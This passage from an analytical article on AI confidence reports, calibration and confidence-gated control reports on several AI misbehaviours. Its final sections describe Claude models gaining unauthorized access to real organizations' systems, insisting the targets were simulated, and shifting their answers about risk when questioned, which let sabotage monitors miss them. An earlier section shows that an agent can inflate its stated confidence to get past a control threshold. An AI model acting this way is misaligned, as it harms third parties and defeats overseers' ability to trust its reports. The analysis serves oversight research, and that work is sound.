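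But the pattern might not hold under a different prompt. Smolin and Wilder checked this by learning how a model's choices depended on its inferred belief under two descriptions of the payoffs, then predicting its choices under a third. They also predicted choices in a subject area they had left out. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but were much worse for weaker ones. For the most capable models, a single stated probability carries most of the same information.

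A correlation isn't enough to explain a past action. Researchers have to change the supposed cause, rerun the decision and see whether the action changes. In the running example, where the threshold is 80% and the true chance of success is 50%, two agents show how the uses come apart:

| Use of the report | Overconfident agent, states 90% | Decoupled agent, states 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting success | Fails, because the agent succeeds half the time | Works |
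| Predicting the next attempt | Works | Works only once the observer knows about the 40-point gap |
| Explaining the attempt | Works, if lowering the estimate to 50% stops the attempt | Fails, because 50% was a reason to decline |

In real models, too, how well a self-report predicts correctness can differ from how well it predicts behavior. On graduate-level science questions in RiskEval, GPT-5-mini's reports were fairly accurate, yet it often answered when they implied that it should decline. In Kumaran's study, the part of a model's rating not explained by its answer probability helped predict whether it would answer, but not whether the answer was right.

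### Correcting bad probabilities

If an agent's reported chances of success are too high, the simplest remedy is to recalibrate them using its past results. Before their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this in a 2025 forum post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* The models only stated their chances of solving coding tasks, and a program accepted or declined each contract by comparing the stated chance with a threshold. A working solution earned 1 and a failed one lost 1.

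Under the direct approach, the program used the estimates unadjusted, with a threshold of 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that the program accepted every contract. Half of them failed, so the average profit was zero. Under the recalibrated approach, the program used whichever threshold would have earned the most on the model's actual results. GPT-4.1's profit rose to about 0.1 per contract, compared with 0.5 for an agent with perfect foresight. The 0.1 is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold and measured the profit on the same results.

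Recalibration helped only when the mix of tasks was neither too easy nor too hard. To see why, suppose that the best threshold leads a program to accept 70% of the contracts the model can fulfill and 50% of those it can't. If f is the share it can fulfill, the average profit is

f × 0.7 − (1 − f) × 0.5.

This gives 0.1 when f is 50%. When f is 90%, it gives 0.58, but accepting everything would earn 0.8. When f is 10%, it gives −0.38, but declining everything would earn 0. With the running example's penalty of 4, the same program would lose 0.65 points per contract even when f is 50%. Recalibration does not change the model's discrimination.

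Training can change the estimates themselves. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to give an answer along with a confidence q. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that score. As with the squared-error scoring rule described earlier, a model does best by reporting its chance p of being right. The reward for a right answer also keeps a model from doing just as well by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest report earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. They found that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training that rewarded only correctness made calibration worse.

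A model trained this way may still choose without using its confidence, so later work such as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains the choice itself.

### Using another model's assessment

A report that only has to predict success doesn't need to come from the agent. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) gave a second model an agent's instructions and proposed action, such as a database query. They used the probabilities the second model gave to particular words and ignored what it wrote about its confidence.

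One method is to ask whether the action is correct and take the probability of "YES". Another is to measure how much more likely the request makes each detail of the action. Suppose an agent is about to refund order 4417 in dollars. The second method might give "dollars" a probability of 80% with the customer's request and 75% without it, so the request hardly supports that detail. If the probability of the order number rises from 0.1% without the request to 60% with it, the request supports that detail strongly. The probability of a wrong order number typically wouldn't rise like this.

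The second model's largest advantage came on hard coding problems, where its score had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. However, this comparison covered only 139 solutions, and Zhao and colleagues used a large open model for it instead of the smaller ones they used elsewhere. Over five other sets of tasks, the second model's advantage in AUROC was just 0.022, meaning it ranked about two more pairs in every hundred correctly than the agent did.

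Part of the benefit comes from reading probabilities instead of written numbers. Zhao and colleagues took both from Qwen3-32B, and the probability of "YES" had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the written confidence on five of six sets of tasks. Both measures came from the same model, so the written number must have left out information that the model had.

Sending the lowest-scoring half of the actions to a person raised the accuracy of the remaining half by 5 to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also showed the scores to the agent, which raised its success rate by about 12 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. Where mistakes gave no visible sign, real scores beat random ones by 7.8 points, so the agent benefited from the scores' content and not just from a prompt to be careful.

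These scores can't explain why the agent acted, because the second model has no information about how the agent made its choice. It also has nothing to score when the agent omits a necessary action, and the method failed on a benchmark where most errors were omissions.

### When the report is sound but the decision isn't

If an agent states good probabilities but doesn't act on them, an outside program can apply the threshold for it. In RiskEval, this produced large gains for some models. If the stated probabilities are too high, they need correcting first, or the agent will pass the threshold when it shouldn't.

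Using a report to control an agent can also give the agent a reason to change the report. The attempt-seeking agent values an attempt at 2 points, so attempting the task is worth 0.5 points to it overall. The rule blocks it if it honestly states 50%, so it gains 0.5 points by stating 80% instead. A squared-error penalty for inaccurate reports would reduce that gain by only 0.09 points on average, which isn't enough to stop it. Researchers should therefore check calibration again after the rule is in place, since an agent that reported honestly when nothing depended on its reports may stop doing so. An independent score from a second model is less exposed to this problem, though an agent could still learn to propose actions that score well.

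If an agent misread the incentives, the prompt should state clearly what success, failure and declining are worth. An instruction to "be careful" doesn't specify whether the agent should require 50% or 95% confidence.

### What a guessing rate leaves out

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test discussed earlier, produces a widely quoted "hallucination rate" that looks like a measure of overconfidence. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version of the test has 3,000 questions and allows no tools. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. It is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

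The rate varies widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets about 60 of them right. The test's net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which here means every question. It scores 60 − 40 = 20, compared with 0 if it had declined them all. But its guessing rate is 100%, because it gave a wrong answer to all 40 questions it didn't get right, instead of declining any. The rate leaves out the 60 correct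 answers that made answering worthwhile.

Because models differ in both accuracy and how often they guess, the top-scoring model can also change with the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and it guessed on about 12/21, or 57%, of the questions it didn't get right. The same subtraction gives the percentage of wrong answers for the two Gemini models, and the last column shows what each model would score if every error subtracted 4 points.

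| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Net score | Score if errors cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 11% | 54 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 40 |

Fable is the best of the three at the actual penalty, but it would be the worst at the higher one if it didn't change its answers. A low guessing rate isn't a sign of knowledge either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

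If a model does guess too much, the rate doesn't show why. The test doesn't collect stated confidence, so an overconfident model can get the same result as one that ignores an accurate confidence estimate. The model may also have misunderstood the task. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) told models that they should answer only if they were confident and that declining was better than a wrong answer. One model could reasonably take "confident" to mean 60% sure and another 95%.

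Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The drop could come from the model estimating its own knowledge better or from it applying a stricter threshold to the same estimates.

### When a false statement is a lie

An agent that says something false may be mistaken, or it may be lying, which requires it to believe the statement is false. Smolin and Wilder point out that tests for deception assume that agents have such beliefs. An agent is overconfident but honest if it states a 90% chance of success, bets accordingly and succeeds half the time.

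The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates dishonesty from inaccuracy. It gives a model a reason to say something false, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. It also tests the model separately with several neutral questions about the same fact. If the neutral answers agree with each other and contradict what the model said under pressure, the benchmark classifies the statement as a lie. If the model says the same false thing in both settings, the benchmark classifies the statement as inaccurate but not dishonest. If the neutral answers conflict, there is no stable belief to compare the statement with.

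The belief in this test is still a report, which the model gives when it has no obvious reason to mislead. Treating that report as the model's belief is reasonable for a settled fact, such as the capital of a country. It is harder to defend when an agent forms a belief during hours of work, because a fresh copy of the model that answers a neutral question hasn't done that work. Smolin and Wilder ask who holds the belief, and find that a model's beliefs change enough during reasoning that it can be useful to treat separate runs as having different beliefs.

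### An agent that said it was in a simulation

The distinction can be difficult to draw, as it was in a set of 2026 incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted because they believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) because it had relied on what the models said they believed.

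In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

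This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the original model had good reason to believe its instructions at first. Suppose it gave the internet a 1% chance of being real, and each piece of evidence was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent pieces, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a 71% chance that the internet was real. Given its instructions, the model could therefore reasonably doubt the first few signs, but not hundreds of them. It could keep its belief only by supposing that a single elaborate simulation had produced them all, which it did.

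Anthropic then reran the decision with edited evidence. At one point in the run, clearer signs that the target was a real system raised the share of responses saying it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the action had seemed acceptable only because the agent sincerely believed it was in a simulation, more doubt about that belief should have made it hold back more often.

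Mythos 5's belief about whether the system was real did affect its actions when the evidence was explicit. In runs where the evidence included a direct statement that the system was on the public internet, the model always gave up its original plan, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. It behaved like an agent whose threshold for stopping was far too high, and seems to have needed near certainty that the system was real. If an action gains 1 point in a simulation and does 9 points of harm in reality, an agent should stop once the chance that the system is real passes 10%.

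Its answers to questions were even less reliable as explanations. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new. Overall, when asked this question after admitting some risk, it switched to denying any risk 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27%, compared with 13%).

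Anthropic argues that when such answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report. That doesn't quite follow, because Wolff and Folli's subjects gave different estimates seven seconds apart with no reason to lie. But random variation wouldn't favor the answer that allowed the model to continue.

Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and only weak and inconclusive signs of hidden doubt in the model's activations. These findings aren't enough to call the model's statements lies by the standard of the MASK benchmark.

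The other models Anthropic studied in depth had different faults. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized this, so it had partly misunderstood the task. An internal research model did test whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic reran its decisions with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When restarted from the point where its original target had shut down, it always quit within four turns. When restarted from a later point, after it had debated whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The instruction both offered a way out and ruled out a penalty, so we can't tell which changed the model's behavior.

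Trusting an agent's explanation without checking it can also weaken oversight. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or severe recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.
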